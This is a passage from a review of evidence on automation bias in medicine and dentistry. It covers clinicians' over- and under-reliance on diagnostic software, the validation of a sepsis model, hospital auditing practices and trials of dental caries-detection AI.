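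Together, these studies make the Polish result look less like a general rule. Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating when they replied to critics. The evidence that AI helps while it is switched on has also grown. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection improved among both stronger and weaker doctors at clinics with the software.

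### Loss of skill or loss of vigilance

Detection rates would fall if doctors lost the skill to recognise a flat growth in a fold of the bowel, or if they kept that skill but became less vigilant and looked less carefully. The Polish study doesn't separate these two explanations. It had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have been at least a rough sign of how carefully they looked.

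Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. This seems right, because skills practised for decades usually fade slowly, and the simulator studies found that habits of attention can change within an hour. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that their doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

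A drop on days without AI is not, strictly speaking, automation bias. The doctors could see that the software was off, so they had no output to trust and could not have mistaken the absence of a mark for an all-clear. If AI did cause the drop, the doctors must have carried over a habit they had formed on days with AI.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more favourable possibility, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this is unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no sign of a benefit elsewhere that would make up for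 the missed adenomas.

Doctors who have lost skill need practice without the software, perhaps a lot of it, while those who have only stopped looking carefully may just need a change of routine. To find out which has happened, researchers could test doctors without AI on similar recorded colonoscopies before and after months of using it, paying them for every growth they find. If the doctors do as well as before on the test but find fewer growths in the clinic, they still have the skill but are looking less carefully.

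Dentists could take the same test with unmarked bitewings. A loss of skill would also worry them because they need to be able to read an X-ray unaided to check the software. A dentist who had lost that ability could check conscientiously and still miss the software's errors.

### Electrocardiograms that the computer misread

ECG machines have printed a computer's interpretation next to the trace for decades, and doctors are supposed to confirm or correct it. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) checked how often doctors did so. They had the traces reread for 1,085 patients with at least one ECG that the computer had read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often calls for blood thinners.

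The computer had been wrong about 382 of these patients (35%). For 92 of the 382 (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. As a result, 39 patients (10% of the 382) received inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, both of which can cause serious harm.

These commission errors had consequences for real patients, which none of the experiments could show. But the study had no comparison group of doctors reading the same traces without the computer, so some of the 92 mistakes might have happened anyway. It also started from ECGs that the computer had flagged, so it could not count patients whose atrial fibrillation both the computer and the doctor had missed. ECG software has changed since 2004, so the 35% can't be assumed to apply to current products.

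### Diltiazem for Dilantin

In the medication mix-up described at the start, a doctor handwrote an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, the brand name of phenytoin, for an elderly patient who had just started having seizures. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) reports that a pharmacy staff member who was fairly new to that clinical area typed "DIL" into the system, was interrupted, and then returned to the task and ordered 300 mg of diltiazem instead.

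A nurse on the ward had correctly copied the handwritten order onto the medication record, so the nurse who believed the dispensing cabinet's screen had a written record of the right drug. PSQH attributes two errors to automation bias, one in the pharmacy and one on the ward.

The interruption may have contributed as much to the pharmacy error as trust in the computer did. The second error is more instructive because the nurse probably took the screen for confirmation from the pharmacy. The screen only displayed what the first person had entered, so it was not an independent check. The same could happen in a dental practice if software writes its findings into the patient's chart and the dentist later reads them as a colleague's opinion.

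### Why incident reports can't give a rate

An incident like this one shows that such errors happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times nurses faced a similar conflict and chose correctly, and nobody reports those cases.

Incident reports are also an unrepresentative sample of failures, because someone has to notice the error, trace it to the technology and take the time to write it up. The diltiazem error was discovered because the patient became ill overnight and the wrong drug was on record. If software leaves a decayed premolar unmarked and the dentist overlooks it, there is nothing to notice that day, and a year later it will look like new decay. Incident reports therefore probably include far fewer omission errors than occur in clinics.

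The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 889 reports of medication errors related to health information technology. Of these errors, 615 (69%) reached the patient, but only eight (0.9%) caused harm. These percentages don't reliably show how often such errors harm patients, because they depend on what staff chose to report. If a hospital encouraged staff to report every trivial slip, the percentage causing harm would fall without the hospital becoming any safer. The reports are still useful for finding out how errors happen, such as when someone types three letters and is interrupted.

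### Drug alerts that prescribers override

Routine data also contain plenty of evidence that clinicians ignore software. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 research review, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that prescribers overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts.

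Overriding an alert is often the right decision, for example when the alert is for an interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years. Nanji's group reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% of them to be appropriate. If the sample was representative, prescribers wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts (53% of alerts were overridden, and 47% of those overrides were inappropriate). This is considerable under-reliance, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians generally follow the computer's advice.

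Experience probably explains much of the difference from Lyell's students, who withheld a safe medicine in 64% of cases after a false alert. The students had been told that the alerts were highly accurate and saw only a few. A prescriber who has clicked through dozens of irrelevant warnings in a week has learned to expect the next one to be irrelevant too. Dismissing alerts without reading them can become as automatic as obeying them, and it involves no more checking.

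High override rates also don't measure what prescribers do when no alert appears. Prescribers who distrust alerts may still assume a prescription is safe when the software doesn't flag it. To test this, researchers would have to compare how often prescribers catch dangerous prescriptions that the software misses with how often they caught similar ones before the software was introduced. Overrides are far easier to count, because the system logs every click.

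## Whether clinicians and hospitals notice when a system performs badly

A clinician who lets individual errors through might still notice over many patients that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this under favourable conditions, in which physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

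The second experiment involved 118 other physicians. The drug again had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians in both experiments rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers counted the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
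|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment (Cohen's d of 0.91 and 0.95, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large) and a somewhat smaller effect on the ratings (0.70 and 0.69).

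Following the labels also distorted the evidence physicians saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover, compared with 14 in the second, so a simple count of recoveries made the labels seem correct. To see that they were wrong, a physician had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated ones, who did equally well in both groups.

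Physicians also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little evidence of how such patients did without the drug. Their ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments. They may have reported the share of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway.

With only sixty patients, about a third of physicians would have seen a gap of 14 points or more between the two treated groups by chance if recoveries were random. A physician who kept some faith in the labels may therefore have been reasonable. But chance would have favoured each label about equally often, so it can't explain the 18.5-point difference in average ratings.

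### Trust in the labels

Physicians rated the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Since the labels contained no information, this rating shows over-trust as defined earlier. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, but a single question asked after the task could easily miss a moderate link between trust and reliance. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians' attitudes, such as trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted an AI's recommendations.

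The experiments were also artificial. Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and relied on their word that they were physicians. The disease was invented, so nobody could draw on medical knowledge of it. The instructions did not mention whether the AI had been validated, so physicians may have assumed it had.

No group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public responded in much the same way to labels not presented as AI-based, so people may defer to labels whatever their source. Nobody asked the physicians to test the AI, and they might have done much better if told to audit it and given all the outcomes in a table.

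Dentists get slower feedback than this, and when they do learn of a missed premolar, they can't connect the miss to the software without a record of what the software marked at the time.

### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of developing it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, which means that it would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported substantially better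 performance.

*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so in 1,000 of them the model would catch about 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms. Staff would notice the false alarms, but they would find it much harder to recognise the misses as failures of the model, because it gave no alert in those cases.

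Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

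### What changed in the second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four US health systems on about 227,000 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

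| | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version ran silently in the background. Its AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The new version did better at every site.

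The model still needs local testing. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than at Emory or Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there. For the same reason, a mark on a bitewing is less trustworthy in a practice where decay is rare.

The new version may also perform less well than the study suggests. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for infection). An alert can prompt a doctor to place these orders, which then make the alert appear correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the researchers would not have counted a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, so the study could not detect cases that both the model and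 the doctors missed.

### How many hospitals test their models

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, only 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some patient groups than others.

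ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, has published newer figures on hospitals that use predictive models, from the same annual survey.

| Tested all or most of their models for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | not asked | 58% |

The 2024 figures rise to 82%, 74% and 79% if we include hospitals that tested only some of their models. Another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy, so very few said they had tested none. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested, any results probably aren't reaching the clinicians who use them.

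*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also analysed the 2024 survey and found slightly lower rates. About 47% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three kinds of testing on most of them, and 33% carried out none.

Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed responded in 2024. A hospital could count a quick look at 50 records as a test of accuracy. The figures also don't cover whether anyone changed or withdrew a model that performed badly.

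In a 2025 survey, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The paper doesn't report how many hospitals tested it, so the most recent testing figures here are from 2024.

### Who has to monitor what

In the United States, the FDA requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The rules exempt physicians' offices, including dentists' offices, from this duty. The rules do not require hospitals or dental practices to measure how often cleared software is wrong on their own patients.

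Reports of harm can't supply that figure, for the reasons given earlier. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper, suggests instead having radiologists regularly read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that a separate federal rule required developers of certified health records software to give users the information they need to evaluate AI tools. The rule makes testing easier but doesn't require it.

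Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people who do so must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the systems according to the maker's instructions. If an organisation has reason to think that a system poses a risk, it must inform the maker and the authorities and stop using the system.

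These articles cover medical software that an outside body has to assess before sale, but the duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices.

Neither article requires a dental practice to measure its software's sensitivity. The maker's instructions will largely determine how much a practice has to measure. A dentist could be fully aware of automation bias, which is one aim of Article 14, without knowing how much decay the software misses.

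### Audits that over-reliance can spoil

Even hospitals that monitor their software may overestimate how well it performs. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Monitoring was still at an early stage, and the most common method was to go back and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand.

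Comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's report works only if the radiologist wrote the report without seeing that output. Otherwise, the two are not independent. Suppose software marks 80 of 100 cancers, and radiologists who use it accept all 80 marks but overlook half of the 20 it leaves unmarked. Their reports will contain 90 cancers, so the software will appear to have a sensitivity of 89% (80 out of 90) when it is really 80%. If the radiologists overlooked all 20, its sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

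The more clinicians rely on the software, the better it looks in this kind of audit, and a good result may then lead them to rely on it more. Auditors can avoid this by using readings made without the software, as in the earlier example of two dentists and 300 old bitewings.

### Why hospitals don't audit

The argument about over-trust might apply to institutions as well as clinicians, with hospital managers skipping audits because they believe their software is accurate. None of the surveys and reviews described here measured what managers believed about a model's error rate, so they can't tie missing audits to over-trust.

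Nong's team suggested some reasons why hospitals might not evaluate their models. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, these include cost, underestimation of the possible harm, lack of technical capacity, lack of financial incentives and a perception that evaluation isn't required. Underestimating harm is close to over-trust, but the team offered all of these as possibilities, not findings. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, lists shortages of time, money and training as barriers to governing AI. It cautions that the studies it covers don't establish cause and effect.

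A lack of outcome data also makes it harder to notice when a system performs badly. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* points out that monitoring often depends on true diagnoses, which take a lot of work to collect. For decay between teeth, the diagnosis may remain uncertain unless a dentist opens the tooth.

Differences in which hospitals test their software fit a shortage of resources better than over-trust. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test locally. Over-trust could explain this only if managers at poorer hospitals trusted their software more, and there is no obvious reason why they would. Hospitals that had built their own models also tested more, but this finding fits either explanation. They have the staff and data to test, and they may also know their models' weaknesses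 better than hospitals that have seen only a supplier's figures.

Everson and colleagues' results also show no clear link between testing and the use of generative AI, which produces text such as draft notes. Among hospitals that carried out all three kinds of testing on most of their predictive models, 40% were already using generative AI. The figure was 61% among those that carried out only one kind and 28% among those that carried out none, so the results don't consistently suggest that enthusiasts test less.

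Researchers could separate these explanations by asking hospital managers how many cases in 100 they expect their software to miss, then offering the hospitals a free audit. If nearly all accepted, cost or staffing had probably stopped them from auditing before. If the managers who expected the fewest misses tended to refuse, over-trust would be a more likely reason.

A bad result doesn't always lead a hospital to change its software either. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the critical evaluation of it, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. Some may have tested the model and found it worked well enough on their own patients, as it did in a few of the outside evaluations. Others may have put off switching or never heard of the result.

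## Studies of dentists and dental students using AI

Researchers could test dentists with planted errors, as Lyell's group tested students on prescribing. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no such dental experiment from 2025 or 2026, although it may have missed one. The closest study, from 2022, involved students using an AI that was wrong about one tooth.

The search also found no results from a Dutch trial at Radboud University Medical Center, registered as NCT07027189. A copy of the registry entry on the trial-tracking website Syfrah (2025) lists a target of 25 dentists and a planned finish on 2 June 2026. Each dentist reads the same bitewings with and without AI, a month apart, and chooses between no treatment, non-invasive treatment and a restoration such as a filling. The AI marks decay but doesn't suggest treatment, according to MedPath's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence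 on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*. The entry lists the trial as not yet recruiting, but nobody had updated it since June 2025, so recruitment may well have started. The trial measures treatment decisions and diagnostic accuracy, so it won't show directly whether dentists check less.

Even less evidence comes from working dental practices. *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Dentistry* (2026) cites a review that found few studies of dental AI in real-world settings. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which dentists read stored X-rays with and without AI, and the researchers don't choose which errors the AI makes.

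Dental software makes many errors. *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs* (2026) tested a commercial product, Diagnocat, on 1,540 tooth surfaces. Its sensitivity was 73.1%, so it missed about a quarter of the decayed surfaces. Its specificity was 94.3%, but about a third of the surfaces it marked as decayed were not.

### More decay found, and more treatment

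In a randomised trial published in 2021 and led by Sarah Mertens, 22 Berlin dentists each read 20 bitewings, ten with the AI software dentalXrai Pro and ten without. Falk Schwendicke, who co-authored this trial and three later studies in this section, co-founded the company that makes the software. In two of the later papers, he and his colleagues state that the company had no part in the work.

Dentists' sensitivity, the share of decayed places they found, was 72% without AI (95% confidence interval 64% to 79%) and 81% with it (74% to 87%). Specificity did not change significantly. The improvement was in detecting decay in the enamel, the hard outer layer of the tooth, and not deeper decay in the dentine beneath it. According to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries*, the researchers suggested that AI helps dentists spot "minute changes" but not more obvious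 ones.

Dentists using AI also chose more treatment, both non-invasive and invasive. Some of the extra invasive treatment may have been a mistake even where the software had correctly marked decay. Non-invasive treatment can often reverse decay that is still in the enamel. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (2026) explains that dentists typically turn to surgical treatment once decay has passed into the dentine. If the AI led dentists to drill into enamel decay they would otherwise have overlooked, checking the mark against the X-ray would not have prevented the mistake, because the mark was correct. But some of the extra treatment may have been for deeper decay that needed it.

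*The ADEPT study* (2021) suggests more clearly that dentists accepted wrong marks. It randomly assigned 23 dentists to read 24 bitewings with or without AssistDent, software that prompts dentists to look at possible enamel decay. An expert panel had already judged every tooth surface.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed surfaces found (of 65) | 44.3%, about 29 | 75.8%, about 49 |
| Healthy surfaces called decayed (of 241) | 3.7%, about 9 | 14.6%, about 35 |

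With AI, a dentist found about 20 more decayed surfaces and raised about 26 more false alarms. About one surface in five was decayed in these images. If only one in twenty had been decayed, the same rates would give 16 more correct findings and 104 more false alarms per 1,000 surfaces. The extra false alarms look like commission errors, but the prompts may also have made dentists readier to report any faint shadow, even on surfaces without a prompt. Counting false alarms separately on prompted and unprompted surfaces would help distinguish these explanations.

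A newer study, *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2025), suggests otherwise. Interns and specialists looking for decay had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 81.9% unaided, and 98.7% and 97.1% with AI. The software alone reached 91.0% and 87.0%, so if it read the same teeth, these clinicians must have overruled most of its errors.

That would be remarkably good checking. If the clinicians and the software made their errors independently, reporting decay whenever either saw it would miss under 2% of the decay but raise false alarms on about 29% of healthy teeth. Reporting it only when both saw it would raise very few false alarms but miss about a quarter of the decay. To avoid both kinds of error, the clinicians had to judge correctly whether the software was right in nearly every disagreement. No other study in this section found checking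 nearly as good, so it would be unwise to rely on this result until someone repeats it.

### Where the Berlin dentists looked

The Berlin researchers also recorded the dentists' eye movements and analysed 349 usable recordings, 170 without AI and 179 with it (Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, 2023, *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection*). All the dentists began with the plain X-ray. Those with AI could then switch coloured overlays on and off, red for decay and blue for restorations such as fillings and crowns.

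| Median number of fixations on | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth with decay or restorations | 138 | 163 | 0.004 |
| Teeth with neither | 32 | 25 | 0.01 |
| Teeth with restorations | 47 | 68 | 0.01 |
| Teeth with decay of any depth | 17 | 17 | 0.31 |
| Teeth with decay in the middle third of the dentine | 43 | 17 | 0.03 |

The dentists' eyes moved most often from one tooth to its neighbour, with or without AI. With AI, they moved this way slightly less often and jumped to the opposite jaw more often.

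Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as efficiency, with the AI sparing dentists some effort on healthy teeth and letting them examine other parts of the image more thoroughly. The same dentists found more decay with AI, which supports this interpretation. The dentists also tended to switch the overlays on in the second half of their viewing, so the researchers infer that they had already read the X-ray thoroughly themselves. Larger areas of decay are easier to see, so dentists may have needed fewer looks at them once the AI had confirmed them.

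The same results could also mean that dentists searched less. Going from tooth to tooth in order helps a dentist look at every tooth, and dentists with AI did it less. They also looked about a fifth less often at teeth without decay or restorations. A dentist can't know that a tooth is healthy before examining it, so someone who passes quickly over sound teeth that the software hasn't marked may also pass quickly over a decayed premolar that it has missed. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues suggest that the dentists may have felt less need to search systematically with the AI's help.

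These recordings can't settle the matter, mainly because the researchers grouped teeth by whether they had decay and not by whether the software had marked them. Searching less would do most harm on decayed teeth without a mark, and the analysis combines these with the marked ones. (Where researchers looked separately at cancers that an AI had missed on mammograms, readers looked at them less and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.)

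The gaze pattern is also ambiguous because the dentists started with the plain image. One dentist might search the plain X-ray tooth by tooth, switch on the overlays and then jump from mark to mark. Over the whole recording, this dentist's gaze would look less systematic than it would have without AI, even though the search was complete. Another dentist, knowing that the overlays were coming, might skim the plain X-ray before going to the marks, and could produce a similar recording. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare how each dentist searched before switching on the overlays with how the same dentist searched without AI. The published analysis covers the whole viewing, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison of gaze movements ignores timing.

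*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) reports when and how long dentists used the AI, apparently in the same trial. On average, they first switched it on 44% of the way through their viewing, though this varied greatly, and had it on for 24% of the time. With AI available, they spent a median of 109 seconds on the task, versus 87 without it, and made 192 fixations on the bitewing, versus 177. Neither difference was statistically significant.

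There is no sign that dentists looked less at the X-ray as a whole, so a large overall drop in searching is unlikely. They may still have divided their attention differently between marked and unmarked teeth. The longer viewing times also weaken the claim of efficiency, if efficiency means working faster. Dentists spent about three of the extra seconds looking at the parts of the screen around the X-ray, where the software displayed its list of findings and a map of the teeth.

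The drop from 43 fixations to 17 on middle-depth decay is the most striking result in the gaze study, but it is weak evidence for either interpretation. It comes from 16 recordings without AI and 24 with it, and it is one of 27 comparisons between the two conditions, of which one or two would probably look significant by chance. For the deepest decay, the median rose from 25 fixations to 35, although this could also be chance. It's hard to see why AI would make dentists look less at middle-depth decay and more at the deepest. The main trial found no significant change in how much dentine decay dentists detected, so even if they did look at it less, there is no clear sign that they missed more of it.

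### Fewer false alarms, but no fewer missed lesions

Pul, Tichy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, tested a later version of the same software on a different task. Thirty dentists in Germany and Turkey looked for dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, which can be a sign of infection. They read 50 panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in a single image, half with AI and half without. Two experts had used three-dimensional scans of the same patients to establish which teeth had lesions, and found them on 106 of the 1,251 teeth.

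| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | False positives without AI | False positives with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dentists (30) | 46.0% | 45.8% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Up to 10 years' experience (17) | 44.0% | 49.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 11 to 15 years (6) | 46.9% | 42.6% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Over 15 years (7) | 50.8% | 41.4% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

AI cut the false-positive rate by more than half, but dentists still missed about 54% of the lesions. Many of these misses were probably unavoidable, because three-dimensional scans reveal lesions that dentists can't see on a panoramic X-ray, however carefully they check.

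The paper's counts give slightly different sensitivities. Dentists without AI found 704 lesions and missed 785, a sensitivity of 47.3%, and dentists with AI found 750 and missed 851, a sensitivity of 46.8%. The counts also fall short of the printed totals, by 81 without AI and by 69 with it. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion that average sensitivity hardly changed.

As with the mammograms, an unchanged average could hide worse detection of the lesions that the software left unmarked. Pul and colleagues don't report separate results for those lesions, or how well the software performed on these X-rays. In an earlier test on other images, the software had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 87% for this kind of lesion.

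Sensitivity did fall among the most experienced dentists, by 9.4 percentage points (confidence interval 2.8 to 16.0). They found more lesions than any other group without AI and fewer than any other group with it. Among the least experienced dentists, sensitivity rose by 5.1 points. At the study's rate of 85 lesions per 1,000 teeth, a senior dentist using AI would miss about 8 more lesions and raise about 12 fewer false alarms for every 1,000 teeth examined. A junior dentist would find about 4 more lesions and raise about 23 fewer false alarms.

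Senior dentists therefore reported fewer lesions with AI, whether or not the lesions were real. They may have raised their threshold for reporting lesions on teeth the AI hadn't marked, or searched those teeth less carefully. The trial did not track eye movements, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Pul and colleagues suggest that the AI may have disrupted the experienced dentists' intuitive reasoning or reinforced their errors.

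The result resembles Povyakalo's finding that CAD harmed the best mammogram readers most. Regression to the mean is less of a concern here, because Pul's group sorted dentists by years of practice and not by their results. However, Pul and colleagues warn that the experience groups were small. Only seven dentists were senior, and each of them read different X-rays with and without AI. Another crossover trial, *AI-Assisted Panoramic Radiography Enhances Caries Detection by Dentists* (2025), offers little evidence for or against the finding, because only three of its 15 dentists were senior.

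Dentists in Pul's trial recommended invasive treatment slightly less often with AI (26.8% of cases) than without it (29.0%), though the difference could be due to chance. Dentists in Mertens's trial chose invasive treatment more often with AI. The results may differ because dentists base treatment on diagnosis, and AI led Mertens's dentists to report more decay and Pul's to report fewer lesions.

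### Students and a wrong mark

Glick, Clayton and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making*, asked 41 dental students in Texas whether each of five molars on X-rays had furcation involvement, which is bone loss between the roots. Twenty of the students also saw an AI's markings and a note that the AI was 80% accurate. The markings matched the judgment of a panel of gum specialists on four of the teeth. On the fifth, the AI marked bone loss that the specialists had judged absent.

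For the four teeth that the AI assessed correctly, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. For the fifth, students who saw the AI's marking were significantly more likely to report bone loss. This is fairly direct evidence of a commission error, because the researchers knew in advance that the AI was wrong about that tooth and had a group working without it, although the evidence comes from one tooth.

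This difference appeared on the only tooth where the AI was wrong, and in the direction of its error, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. Luck is still possible, because with five teeth to compare, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. A better reason for caution is that the tooth was hard to judge. Even the specialists agreed only moderately when they labelled X-rays like these, and settled their disagreements by consensus.

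Glick and colleagues describe the students as over-reliant, but the students did not necessarily over-trust the AI as defined earlier. They had been told, correctly, that it was right about four teeth in five. A student who expects to be right less often has good reason to follow it on a difficult tooth. The timings don't show that the students checked less either. Those with AI spent an average of 15.5 seconds on the question and those without it 17.7 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students also took the survey remotely, so some may have been distracted.

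A more recent pilot trial, *The impact of training dental students* (2025), gave some students a training session before they used an AI platform to look for decay. Trained students had a sensitivity of 63% and an accuracy of 69%, compared with 59% and 68% for the others. The pilot was mainly for planning a larger trial, which will need at least 31 students in each group and is intended to assess whether training affects how far students agree with the AI's predictions. Agreement is a poor measure of safe use, because a student who accepts every prediction without looking at the X-ray would score perfectly. The trial would be more informative if it measured agreement separately for correct and wrong predictions.

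### Opinions about over-reliance

In an opinion letter, *Automation bias: a growing risk in AI-assisted dentistry*, Mehrabanian (2026) recommends making dentists justify their decisions instead of accepting the software's output. Mehrabanian also suggests that showing them wrong AI outputs during training may make them more vigilant.

In *Perceptions of dental students on the integration of artificial intelligence*, Suri, Gohel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 92 third-year students at the University of Florida who had used Overjet Caries Assist in a radiology course, and 66 responded. Most agreed that AI had made them better at detecting decay (89.4%) and at understanding X-rays (92.4%). Only 16.7% thought the curriculum had prepared them to use AI in practice, and 45.5% felt confident about doing so.

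Suri and colleagues also report that 81.8% of students agreed that AI "has affected my development of traditional clinical skills and critical thinking". They interpret this as concern that AI might hinder the students' clinical skills, which is doubtful because the statement doesn't specify whether the effect was good or bad. Agreement with it also correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement that AI had improved their understanding of X-rays, so many students may have meant a good effect. The students rarely mentioned over-reliance in their written comments.

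The survey can't show whether the students over-trusted the software, because it didn't ask how much decay they expected Overjet to miss.

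## What can be carried over from medicine to dentistry

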